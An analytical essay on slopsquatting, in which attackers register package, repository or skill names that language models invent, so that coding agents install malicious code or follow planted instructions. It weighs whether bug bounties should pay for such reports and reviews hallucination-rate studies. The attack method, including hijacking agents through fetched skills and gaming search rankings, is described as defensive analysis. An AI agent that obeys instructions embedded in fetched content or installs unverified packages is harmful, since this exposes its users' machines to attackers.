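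Duplicates are a harder problem. Two researchers who report different names from the same model may have found two flaws or two symptoms of one. And if several companies' models invent the same name, it's unclear which company should pay. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, so a researcher could send each name to all four companies and claim 416 rewards, worth $104,000 at $250 each.

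New models complicate this further. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared only about 18% of the package names that either one invented. If Anthropic stopped one of them from producing a reported name, we would still know little about whether the other produces it.

A company could avoid most of these disputes by defining the flaw by its cause in a particular product, regardless of which package name the model invents. It would then pay one bounty for the flaw and test the fix on a large sample of questions. This is workable, but few existing rules seem to have been written for this approach, and an analyst who has only the ordinary rules on reproduction and duplicates has a fair reason to hesitate.

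### The team that can fix it

Google has made the most practical argument for a separate reporting channel. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the feedback functions inside Google's products capture the details its AI safety teams need to diagnose a model's behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". A bounty analyst can't retrain a model and would have to forward the report anyway.

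Piao and colleagues write, in what they call a provocative simplification, that software engineers receive ordinary bug reports and data scientists receive the AI ones. They don't know whether companies really divide the work this way and suggest that someone find out.

Feedback buttons work better for reporting ordinary wrong answers than for reporting slopsquatting. Showing that a model predictably invents a package name takes many answers and a check of the registry, but a button records only one conversation. A researcher who queries the model through its API, as Churilov did, may never see the button.

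Researchers also have less reason to use the alternative channels. Piao and colleagues identified eight vendors that send AI problems to a separate channel, and none of those channels offers a reward. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists this kind of redirection as a significant limitation of current AI bounty programs.

A company can still pay for reports of problems that its model team has to fix. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that work across a wide range of harmful questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Jailbreaks, like invented names, involve what a model writes, and Anthropic uses the program to test the safeguards around its models. Some remedies for invented names also don't require retraining, such as making an assistant search for a repository before fetching it.

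Kotsovinos and Flynn are right that the report has to reach people who can change the model, but a company can route it to them internally after accepting it, as OpenAI already does between its two bounty programs. A company could handle invented names the same way while still maintaining that they aren't vulnerabilities. It would need to accept evidence in bulk and tell the researcher which team has the report. It could decide separately whether to pay.

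## The case for accepting them as security vulnerabilities

People who want bounty programs to accept these reports think an invented package name is a security problem because someone can register it. Whoever does so decides what the name refers to, and can change it later by uploading a new version. An invented court case gives nobody this power, because nobody can add a matching judgment to the law reports.

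### An attacker and a victim

Many exclusions for model behavior fit cases where someone is alone with a chatbot, so the person who types the prompt also receives the result. In 2024, OpenAI gave examples such as getting the model to "say bad things to you" or "write malicious code for you".

In slopsquatting, the attacker and the victim are different people, and the victim makes an ordinary request without trying to trick the model. Spira and colleagues assume the attacker can do only two things, both open to anyone: find out which repositories or skills are popular, and register a new one. Many earlier prompt injection attacks required the attacker to send the victim an email or a shared document, but this one doesn't. Because many people make the same popular request, the attack can reach many machines, and Spira and colleagues expect attackers to use it to build botnets, networks of hijacked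 computers that can mine cryptocurrency or knock websites offline.

They also distinguish HalluSquatting from package squatting. In their view, a squatted package compromises the software a developer builds with the model's help, whereas HalluSquatting takes over the AI application itself while it runs. The distinction is less clear when an agent installs the package, since the malicious code may then run immediately. But it could still help a reporter, because a hijacked assistant looks more like a flaw in the assistant than a bad package in a customer's project does.

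In reply to the argument that the user chose to install the package, Nesbitt argues that a developer who writes an import line is asserting that they know which package they want. The security of package registries had always depended on this, but when a model writes the line, "nobody made that assertion".

This is a security matter because it involves an attacker and a victim, but that doesn't establish whose product is at fault. Similarly, when a con artist defrauds a bank's customers by phone, the phone network may be working perfectly.

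### What companies paid for dependency confusion

The best precedent for paying is Alex Birsan's work on dependency confusion. According to PortSwigger's *Bug hunter rewarded with $130k payout for ‘dependency confusion’ vulnerability*, Birsan got the idea from a file of internal PayPal code that a friend had shared with him. The file listed public and private packages, and some of the private names were still unregistered on npm.

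Birsan uploaded packages to npm under private names like these, and later did the same on the Python and Ruby registries. During installation, the npm packages collected basic information about each machine and sent it back disguised as DNS lookups, which computers use to find internet addresses. The attack worked without any action from the developers at the organizations he got into, most of which had over 1,000 employees.

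Microsoft paid $40,000, its highest bounty, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each, according to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalog of attacks. Those four payments total $130,000, about all of Birsan's reported earnings. The problem also received a CVE identifier under one of Microsoft's Azure products, according to LIFARS's *Widespread supply chain vulnerability exposed as security researcher hacks 35 tech giants* (2021). OpenAI's CVE policy, by contrast, excludes hallucinations.

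The companies had good reason to pay even though npm had done nothing wrong. An outsider's code had run inside their networks, and it was up to each company to fix the cause in its own projects or build systems. For Python, Willison (2021) pointed to pip's `--extra-index-url` setting, which lets pip install a public package instead of a private one if the public version number is higher. CNCF lists a different setting as a remedy and classes the root cause as closest to "negligence".

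### How well the comparison holds

PayPal was the victim of its own faulty setup, whereas in slopsquatting the AI company produces the faulty output and its customer is the victim. Most of Birsan's bounties therefore show only that companies pay to protect themselves.

Microsoft's CVE is a closer match because it concerns a product that customers use. Microsoft also published advice on configuring package sources safely, so it took some responsibility for a risk that depended partly on customers' settings. An AI company could do the same for a coding agent that runs on a customer's laptop.

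Hallucinated package names are also harder to correct than a badly configured build server. The server can keep fetching the wrong package until someone changes a setting, while a language model invents names some of the time and has no setting that stops it.

A coding agent, however, is more than a model. Its maker also decides whether it must look up a name before fetching anything, which is much like choosing a configuration setting. Spira and colleagues found that Cursor's command-line agent chose the right repository 93% of the time when it searched the web before copying one, and 1% of the time when it didn't. The precedent is therefore fairly strong for an agent that acts on names it hasn't checked, but weak for a chatbot that only invents them.

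### How OWASP and MITRE classify the attack

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes top-ten lists of security risks for software developers. Its 2025 list for applications that use language models includes misinformation, which *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls "a core vulnerability" of such applications. The first attack scenario in that entry describes slopsquatting without using the term.

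A company could cite the same page to reject a report. The page also covers fake legal cases and the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed travelers, and its second scenario is a bad medical chatbot with no attacker. OWASP put invented packages in this category even though the same list has a separate one for supply-chain risks, so an analyst who treats an invented package as another wrong answer is following OWASP's grouping.

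OWASP (2026) updated its list of LLM risks in August, moving misinformation from ninth place to seventh. The new definition covers false or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It therefore covers an agent that installs a package whose name the model made up.

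The higher ranking is weaker evidence. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP combined a vote among practitioners, which counted for three quarters of the result, with data from 7,714 recorded incidents. Misinformation ranked much higher in the incidents than in the vote. But those incidents include every kind of misinformation, so the ranking doesn't measure how often anyone squats on invented package names.

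OWASP (2025) also published a separate list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. One category is unexpected code execution, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes as agents producing or running unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". An agent that installs a squatted package without checking it fits this description. The same invented name can therefore count as misinformation when a chatbot suggests it and as unexpected code execution when an agent installs the package.

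MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, runs ATLAS, a catalog of how people attack AI systems. ATLAS divides slopsquatting into two techniques. *Discover LLM Hallucinations* covers questioning a model to find things it hallucinates, and warns that different models can hallucinate the same things, so an attacker who tests one model may endanger another's users. *Publish Hallucinated Entities* covers creating the hallucinated thing, which may be a package, a website or an email address.

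ATLAS supports treating slopsquatting as an attack, but it doesn't assign the flaw to a product. PromptRiskDB's *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, places the technique under "Resource Development", the stage in which attackers prepare what they need. Catalogs of this kind also include phishing, but a phishing email doesn't necessarily expose a bug in the email program.

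### OpenAI's exception in three situations

OpenAI's bug bounty excludes model output unless the output has a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. Whether an invented package name qualifies depends on what the product does with it.

Suppose first that a chatbot gives a hallucinated package name in an answer. A researcher can verify that the model wrote the name and that the registry has no such package, but neither fact shows a security impact. If a user later installs a malicious package registered under that name, the code runs on the user's computer, which isn't an OpenAI service, so the report doesn't qualify.

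Now suppose that a coding assistant adds the name to a project file, such as the list of packages that a Python program needs. Weeks later, an automated build server may install everything on the list, or a colleague may do so without having seen the chat or any warning that the assistant makes mistakes. A researcher can show the altered file, but no harmful code has run yet, and the developer may have had a chance to review the change. OpenAI could reasonably reject this report too, although the argument that the user made an informed choice is much weaker.

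If an agent installs the package itself, a researcher can show that code ran. But read literally, the exception could still exclude the attack, whether the code ran on a developer's laptop or in a sandbox on OpenAI's computers. The damage to a laptop may be serious, but the laptop doesn't belong to OpenAI. Code in the sandbox does run on an OpenAI service, but the company may regard that as normal. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI called running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox "an intended product feature".

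A broader reading would count the agent as the affected service, wherever it runs. OpenAI's safety bounty comes closer to this, since it covers harmful actions by the company's agents. The security rules would be clearer if eligibility depended on whether an attacker can cause harm *through* an OpenAI product.

0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla for flaws in other companies' AI products, already uses a test like this. The test in its *Program Scope*, as of April 2026, is whether a researcher can "achieve arbitrary read, write, or execute through the application". The program offers $2,500 to $7,500 for unauthorized changes to data, including files on disk, and $5,000 to $15,000 for unauthorized code execution. Flaws that affect only a model's output are in a separate category.

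By this test, the printed name is a model problem, the altered project file might count as an unauthorized change, and the installation looks like code execution. However, 0DIN says that application flaws "involve prompt injection". HalluSquatting meets this condition because the fetched repository or skill contains instructions for the agent. An ordinary squatted package may contain only malicious code, so 0DIN could still reject a report of one. The program covers Cursor, so Mozilla might pay for an attack that Cursor considers ineligible.

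### The problem of proof

The most direct way to prove the danger is to register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package. But once the package is public, the researcher can't control who installs it. People who never agreed to take part in a test might do so, such as a student or someone working at a hospital.

Bounty rules tend to forbid this sort of experiment. OpenAI's 2024 rules told researchers to test only systems within the program's scope, use only their own accounts and leave other people's data alone. PyPI and npm aren't OpenAI systems, and a researcher whose test package reports back from a stranger's machine has collected that person's data.

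Permission was less of a problem for Birsan because a private package name usually leads to a particular company, which can give it. His earnings came from bounty programs and pre-approved penetration tests, according to MacRumors' *researcher breaches systems of over 35 companies* (2021). With a hallucinated name, nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who might ask a chatbot the same question.

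A company can therefore require proof of harm while forbidding the experiment that would provide it. A researcher who follows the rules can only describe what would probably happen, and an analyst can then dismiss the report as theoretical.

One partial solution is to publish an empty package. In a case recorded in ATLAS and copied by PromptRiskDB, researchers uploaded one under a hallucinated name and counted more than 30,000 downloads. They showed that the name attracted requests, and they did so without running harmful code on anyone's machine. But they couldn't tell from the download count alone who made the requests or whether a model had recommended the package to them.

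Spira and colleagues went further, with approval from their university's ethics board. To test skills, they registered the invented names and published copies of the real skills under them, so that anyone who installed one by accident would still get the skill they wanted. After measuring how often assistants chose these copies, the researchers added malicious instructions to a copy on their own test machine and checked whether the assistant followed them.

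The researchers didn't need to register anything for most of their repository tests. They recorded the commands that coding agents proposed but didn't let the agents run them. For the final test, they registered one invented account name and uploaded a copy of the real project. They made the repository private between experiments and deleted it at the end.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of that final test. Its main text says the researchers briefly put the malicious instructions in the GitHub repository, but its ethics appendix says they changed only the downloaded files on their own device. If the main text is right, a stranger could have fetched the instructions while the repository was public.

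For packages, a researcher could put a package with the invented name in a private registry and have the test machine fetch from there instead of the public registry. The report would include the rate at which the model produces the name, a search showing that the name is missing from the public registry, and a recording of the agent installing the private package.

Such a test can't prove that the public registry would accept the name or miss the malware. A company that wants that evidence is better placed than an outside researcher to ask the registry or reserve the name itself. It could also accept the rest of the evidence as enough to show that its agent behaves unsafely.

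### Paying for the product flaw

A narrower rule would reward researchers for showing that a product acts on names it hasn't verified. The flaw would be that the product installs a package, fetches a repository or edits a project's package list using a name that came only from the model. The particular name would be evidence of the flaw, much as a file that crashes a program is evidence of a bug.

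Paying once for each flaw would also give people less reason to register names in the hope of a reward. TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks* reports that more than 275 copycat packages, named after private components at major companies, appeared on npm within a week after Birsan published his work. Paying for each hallucinated name could start a similar rush.

The narrower rule also gives the company something definite to fix, as OpenAI's safety bounty requires for flaws outside its listed categories. Spira and colleagues suggest checking the user's request for words such as "clone" or "install", inspecting the agent's plan for attempts to fetch something, and changing the fetching tool so that it won't run until the agent has searched. OWASP's 2026 list similarly recommends designing the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important, instead of trying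 to "build a model that cannot be fooled" (quoted by Invicti).

The main objection is that "verified" is hard to define. Checking that a package exists won't help after an attacker has registered it, and a search can return the attacker's version. Spira and colleagues found that ClawHub's search ranks skills partly by their descriptions, which the publishers write. An attacker can write a description that ranks a fake skill above the real one, and an assistant that installs the top result will install the fake. In the researchers' repository tests, one project's name was so easily confused with another's that every model chose wrongly about half the time, even when the user worded the request in a way that worked for most other projects.

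A company might therefore add a search step, close the report and still leave its users exposed. But the step would at least give researchers a security check to test. If someone found a way around it, the bypass would look much more like the vulnerabilities that bounty programs already accept.

Companies may also worry about where their responsibility would end. Since a squatted name looks real to the agent, a useful rule would have to cover any name the model supplied from memory, including those of real packages. A company might then face complaints whenever its agent installed a genuine package that later turned out to be malicious. It could limit the bounty to names that were unregistered when the researcher tested them, but its engineers would still need to protect users from both squatted packages and genuine ones that turn malicious.

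Others may find the rule too narrow because it excludes ordinary chatbots. Lanyado's 2023 demonstration, in which ChatGPT recommended a package and a person installed it, wouldn't qualify. Anyone who considers the recommendation itself the vulnerability would still have nowhere to claim a reward, and people who copy commands from a chatbot would remain at risk.

Some agents install software without asking only because the user has turned off the usual confirmation, and a company can fairly argue that this user accepted more risk. But in tests by Spira and colleagues, the coding assistant Cline approved certain Python commands automatically by default, so the user hadn't made that choice. A company's bounty program could therefore cover what its products do under their default settings.

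## How often models invent package names, and how predictable the names are

Published rates of package hallucination for ordinary programming questions range from about 2% to 63%. Much of that spread exists because the studies tested different models on different questions and didn't all count the same thing. Even when the rate is high, registering an invented name is only useful to an attacker if the model later gives the same name to someone else.

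### The first large study

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Three were commercial (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run. The models are now old, but later researchers still use the study as their baseline.

Half of the programming questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Each tested model answered about 19,200 questions per language, though two answered only in Python, for a total of 576,000 answers.

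Package names are hard to extract from a model's answer. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, and although code usually has import lines, the names in them can differ from the package names. The researchers therefore asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately which packages would help with the original problem. They then checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024.

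The models generated 2.23 million package references, 19.7% of them to packages that didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B, a small open model from Meta, reached 26% and 36%.

The study found 205,474 distinct invented names, a large potential supply for attackers, but the three commercial models produced less than 5% of all the invented references. Most of the rest came from open models much weaker than the products most people were using.

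### Asking the same question again

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B repeat the package names they invent when writing Python. They randomly chose 500 questions that had already produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time, 39% never did, and 18% came back some of the time.

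The 43% figure covers only names that had already appeared once, so it favors names that models repeat often. Suppose that 50 questions always produce the same invented name and another 50 produce one in a tenth of answers. Asking each question once would turn up about 55 names, and 50 of those, or 91%, would be names that always return, although only half of the questions behave that way. This bias hardly matters to an attacker, who also starts from names that have already appeared.

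The 39% may also include some useful names, since a name that appears in 10% of answers has about a 35% chance of not appearing in any of ten attempts.

There are two reasons to expect less repetition in everyday use. The first is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. The paper doesn't give a separate temperature for the reruns. If they also ran at 0.01, some of the repetition came from the low temperature.

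The other reason is that they repeated each question word for word. Real users word the same question differently, and the test can't show whether a reworded question would produce the same invented name.

### Five models from 2026

Churilov asked five newer models the same set of questions and collected 199,840 answers. He asked each question only once, so his data can't be used to measure how often a model invents the same name again when the question is repeated.

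Churilov reports two rates. The mention-level rate, which Spracklen and colleagues also used, is the share of package references that are hallucinated. The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated reference. Lanyado counted questions in much the same way for the early figures.

The mention-level and generation-level rates can differ quite a bit. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Forty contain a total of 100 package references, and the other 60 contain none. If four references are invented, and two of those are in the same answer, the mention-level rate is 4% (4 of 100 references) and the generation-level rate is 3% (3 of 100 answers).

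| Model | Mention-level rate | Generation-level rate | Generation-level, Python | Generation-level, JavaScript |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest generation-level rate but the highest mention-level rate. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, possibly because Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Answers without code contain no invented packages, so they lower the generation-level rate but don't affect the mention-level rate. The mention-level rate is the better guide to how far to trust a model when it names a package.

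Every model invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript. Roughly one Python answer in 17 to 26 contained an invented package, compared with one JavaScript answer in 90 to 170. In 2024, JavaScript had the higher rate. Churilov suggests that Python package names are more varied, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name, but he didn't test this.

The choice of questions affected the rate of invented names about as much as the choice of model. Models invented 2.3% to 3.1% of their package references when answering Stack Overflow questions, depending on the age of the questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% when answering questions written by a language model. Each of the model-written questions was based on the description of a particular package, so they may involve specialized packages more often than programmers' questions do.

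Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, and that DeepSeek's open model has caught up with the closed ones. The second conclusion is fairly well supported, since a gap of more than 16 percentage points has closed. The first is less certain, because he compares his figures, which combine Python and JavaScript, with GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone (3.59%). GPT-4 Turbo's combined rate is 3.76%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.38% against 3.59%) and better in JavaScript (2.04% against 4.00%).

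The two studies also collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model for a list. The questions have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make those models' rates misleadingly low. For these reasons, differences of about a percentage point between 2024 and 2026 don't mean much.

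The newest model in Churilov's study came out in March 2026. No one appears to have published a measurement of package hallucination for any model released since summer 2026.

### How counting errors change the result

For the November 2026 version of his paper, Churilov changed how he checked the same model answers and replaced all the figures in the earlier versions. The mention-level rates fell by about a fifth, from between 4.62% and 6.10% to between 3.63% and 5.02%, and the number of names invented by all five models fell from 127 to 104.

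The largest correction concerned import names. A Python programmer installs the image library `scikit-image` under that name but writes `import skimage` in the code. That import line is correct, but a study that treats every import as a package name will record it as a hallucination. Churilov now excludes such a name if a public mapping connects it to a real package and the models never used it in an install command. He keeps the name if it appears in even one install command, because the package manager would fetch whatever was registered under it. The rule removed between 144 and 207 references per model.

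The earlier versions also counted some real packages as invented, because they compared names with package lists from 2025 that lacked anything published between the list and the test. This error affected 45 to 77 references per model.

Churilov now checks the live registries, using two methods for each and repeating the check at least 12 hours later. He also compares the date when a package first appeared with the time of the model's answer. Without that comparison, if a squatter registered a hallucinated name after the model wrote it, a later check would find the package and mark the answer as correct. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because their package lists may already have contained squatted names.

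The old count of 127 shared names was wrong even by the old method, which gives 139 when applied to the stored data. Of those 139, 26 were correct import names, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three were names Churilov couldn't classify.

Some errors probably remain. The mapping covers about 1,157 import names, so rarer ones still count as hallucinations. Churilov's program can also miss invented names, because it recognizes only `pip install` and `npm install`, and developers also use other tools and files to list dependencies.

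Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a simple PyPI lookup wrongly marks modules such as `os` and `math` as invented, because they come with Python and have no page on PyPI. Across eight small models, this mistake raised the average Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. With one method of correcting the models' answers, the increase reached 9.4 percentage points.

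None of Churilov's candidate names were built-in modules. The 2024 figures might include some, because Spracklen and colleagues describe no step for removing them, and a model asked which packages some code needs could easily list them. Built-in modules may therefore have inflated their Python rates, even if squatted names had the opposite effect.

A badly written extraction program can distort the results far more than any of this. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that checks the packages a model recommends. An early version picked up ordinary English words such as "and" from the text around the code, and it rejected the model's answers to 79% of questions. After they fixed the extraction and added a table of import names, the figure was about 30%, although the two sets of questions only partly overlapped.

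### Leading questions

Raj and Sahu also tested how much the wording of a request matters. They wrote 300 Python requests by hand and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta small enough to run on a personal computer. If their tool flagged a package in the answer, the model got one more try. They counted a failure if the new answer still contained a flagged package.

The model failed on 28.7% of requests overall. It failed on 0% to 10% of requests in routine categories such as data engineering and basic scripts, and on 40% to 73% in categories designed to provoke an invention. Some of these leading requests named a made-up package, and others asked for something like the newest and most capable library for a task. Each category had only 5 to 30 requests, so the individual percentages are rough, but the difference between routine and leading requests is large.

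Even so, when ten requests named specific fake packages, the model recommended the exact fake in only one case. In three others it recommended a similar name that the tool also flagged, and in the remaining six it recommended real packages.

These percentages can't be compared with Churilov's because the tool flags suspicious-looking packages that exist as well as invented ones. Half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the study's examples and found them all on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which formats text tables and was last released in 2012. When a model recommends it for extracting tables from PDF files, the right package is probably `tabula-py`. The user gets the wrong package, but a squatter can't register a name that is already taken.

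Djire and colleagues saw a similar effect when they planted fabricated package names in prompts, which raised the hallucination rate by up to 45 percentage points. In Ruby, the worst of the four languages they tested, the rate reached 81% to 95%. The rates without planted names are more relevant to slopsquatting, because attackers usually can't influence what victims ask.

### Small models and other languages

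Small models often invent packages even without bait. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found overall rates from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen model. In each of the three model families tested in two sizes, the larger model's rate was about 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Churilov limits his conclusion to leading models and warns that smaller ones may still have rates like those of 2024. A retraining method described in *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) cut the rate of invented packages by 88%.

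The highest rate for ordinary questions is 63.1%, for the smallest Qwen model in Rust. This figure pools all the packages the model named, so questions that produced long lists of invented names count more. Weighting every question equally gives 39.8% for the same answers.

Krishna and colleagues compared Python, JavaScript and Rust in January 2025. According to Djire and colleagues, the study found that the rate of invented package names varied with the language, the size of the model and how specific the request was.

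*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) studied Rust packages, called crates, in more detail and with stronger models. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, made 48,494 references to crates, and 22.2% of these were to invented crates. Gemini had the lowest rate at 16.2% and Claude the highest at 26.9%. On average, the commercial models did slightly worse than the open ones.

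Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in Rust is more than three times its rate in Churilov's study, but much of the difference has little to do with slopsquatting. About 45% of the crates counted as invented were real parts of Rust, mostly from its standard library, that the model had treated as separate packages. Leaving those out would lower the overall rate from 22% to roughly 12%. Naming a crate in Rust code also doesn't download it, because the developer has to list it in a separate project file first. The 22% therefore mainly measures how often the code would fail to build.

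Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from larger models. Six sizes of Qwen's coding model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all had hallucination rates between 18.8% and 21.6%. Djire and colleagues, however, found that larger models did better, including in Rust. The results may differ because Djire and colleagues asked for bare lists of packages, while Zheng and colleagues took the names from finished code and so also counted errors caused by confusion over the standard library.

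### Names that several models invent

An attacker who registers a name that only one model produces can reach only that model's users. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in the output of only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families. In Churilov's data, a pair of models shared on average about 22% of the names that either one invented. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 34%.

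Most invented names come from one model or a few, but the names that all five models in Churilov's study invented appear far more often. These 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, yet they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for each of the other names. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a name that all five models invented must appear at least five times, but 26 is well above that minimum.

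Churilov offers two explanations for the overlap. Models from different companies learn from many of the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by an informal name or its import name. Models also apply naming conventions too broadly. Code for the JavaScript framework Ember imports modules under names such as `@ember/service`, which looks like a package but comes inside Ember's main package. Four of the 104 shared names are of this type, and outsiders can't register them, just as they can't register the DBML name. If Churilov is right, a company that retrains its own model won't stop other companies' models from inventing the same names.

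Spracklen and colleagues found that an attacker would have difficulty guessing invented Python package names without asking a model. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two characters of a real package's name, and 48.6% were at least six characters away. About 9% were names of real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python, and fewer than 0.2% were names of packages that no longer existed.

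Excluding standard-library mix-ups, 86% of invented Rust references were within five characters of a real crate's name, and many differed only by a missing hyphen. Guessing names would therefore work better for Rust than for Python, where an attacker would mostly have to query the models. Churilov's bill showed that querying them is affordable.

### From a rate to an attack

Two models can have the same hallucination rate but differ greatly in how many references an attacker catches by registering one invented name. For example, each might invent 40 of every 1,000 packages it names. Registering one name would catch a single reference if the model invented 40 different names, but all 40 if it repeated the same name.

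What an attacker would want to know is how many people will see a particular name. For each question *q*, let *n* be the number of times people ask it and *p* the chance that the answer contains the name. The expected number of answers containing the name is then the sum over all questions:

Σ *n*(*q*) × *p*(*q*)

The studies behind the published rates weight every test question equally, and none measured how often real users ask each one. They also count all the invented names together, so the rates don't show how often any one name appears.

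A typical shared name in Churilov's study appeared about once in 7,700 answers, because most of the questions were unrelated to it. It might appear in nearly every answer to the one question that prompts it.

The attacker also has to be able to register the name. PyPI said that 41 of the PyPI names on Churilov's earlier shared list were still available, without saying which, and Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names could be registered. The PyPI part of the list has since changed, and Churilov gives no new estimate for it or any estimate for the 2,178 names outside the shared list.

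Finally, someone has to install the package, which an import line doesn't do. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo's 19,200 Python answers contained only 52 invented names in install commands, or at most one answer in about 370. The rate may be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers had told the models to provide only code and to add other text only when absolutely necessary. A developer who gets an error about a missing package may also try to install whatever name the error message gives, but none of these studies observed what developers do then.

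## Whether attackers register the names and anyone installs them

There is less public evidence for each later stage of the attack. Outsiders can register many of the names that models invent, and roughly 1% of the names in Churilov's study were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Nobody appears to have documented a theft or break-in that began with a hallucinated package name.

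### Which names an outsider can register

On April 29, 2026, Churilov reported the names that all five of his models had invented and asked PyPI's security team and Socket which ones an outsider could register. Socket ruled out six of the 18 npm names: the four Ember names, one that belonged to an existing package, and one that npm controlled through the kind of placeholder it leaves after removing malware.

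The 41 PyPI names still open were about a third of the 121 on the list, by Churilov's later count. PyPI didn't identify the 41, so outsiders can't tell whether they include the names that models invent most often.

Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reported many invented packages for Go and .NET that an attacker couldn't use. Go has no central registry, and a package's name is the web address of its code. Many of the invented addresses pointed to missing repositories under accounts or domains that already had an owner. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google" for particular publishers. A high rate of invented names in these languages can therefore overstate the opportunity for attackers.

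### What happened after the list leaked

The day after sending out his list, Churilov accidentally uploaded it to the public repository for his research. He noticed in July, but copies stayed online until November 7, and another user's copy of the repository still contains the list. He used the mistake as a natural experiment. If publishing invented names helps attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar names that stayed private.

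The corrected list has 104 names. Churilov compared them with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, since these were the most similar, and matched the two groups by how often the names appeared and how long they were. He committed to this plan before checking the registries. The matching left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones. By November 7, none of the 87 had been registered, while two of the 101 had. Without the matching, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones had been registered, or about 1% of each group.

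This doesn't show that publishing such a list is safe. If about 1% of names normally attract a registration, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the share among published names reached about 10.5%. Churilov's 95% confidence interval for the matched names rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for all the names allows an increase of up to 4.2 points, which would be almost five times the normal rate.

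Attackers may also never have seen the list. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and only one person is known to have copied the repository. PyPI would have rejected most of the listed names anyway. The result might be quite different if someone posted a list of available names on a popular forum.

The overall figure, 25 registrations among 2,282 names (1.1%), is also hard to interpret. Churilov had no comparison group of plausible names that no model had invented, so some of the 25 may be coincidences, in which a developer chose a sensible name that a model had already invented. But the 2,282 names include some that nobody could have registered, which lowers the rate. If only 40% were available, which is a guess based on the leaked list, the rate among available names would be about 2.7%.

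Churilov mainly checked the registries' records for the 25 packages, not their contents. Twenty-two contained files, which he didn't inspect. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. The package under the only registered name from the published list was also empty, which he confirmed by listing its files without running anything. The last was a package that npm had removed for containing malware.

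That npm package is the clearest known case of a model inventing a name and an attacker then publishing malware under it. But the records don't show whether the attacker got the name from a model, or whether anyone installed the package. The 22 packages that Churilov didn't inspect could also contain more malware.

### Names that had already held malware

The models also suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, under which someone had published malware before Churilov ran his tests. He left them out of the 2,282 because they weren't clearly new inventions. The npm names already led to placeholders, and he couldn't date the deleted PyPI packages.

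A developer who followed one of these suggestions at the wrong time would have installed malware, but that doesn't show that the attackers used models to find the names. They may have chosen misspellings of popular packages, and the models may have picked up those names from code or security reports.

Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models keep suggesting them after the malware is gone. npm still holds the 13 npm names, so they are less of a concern. The ten PyPI names would be more worrying if PyPI let someone register them again, but Churilov didn't establish whether it does.

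### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

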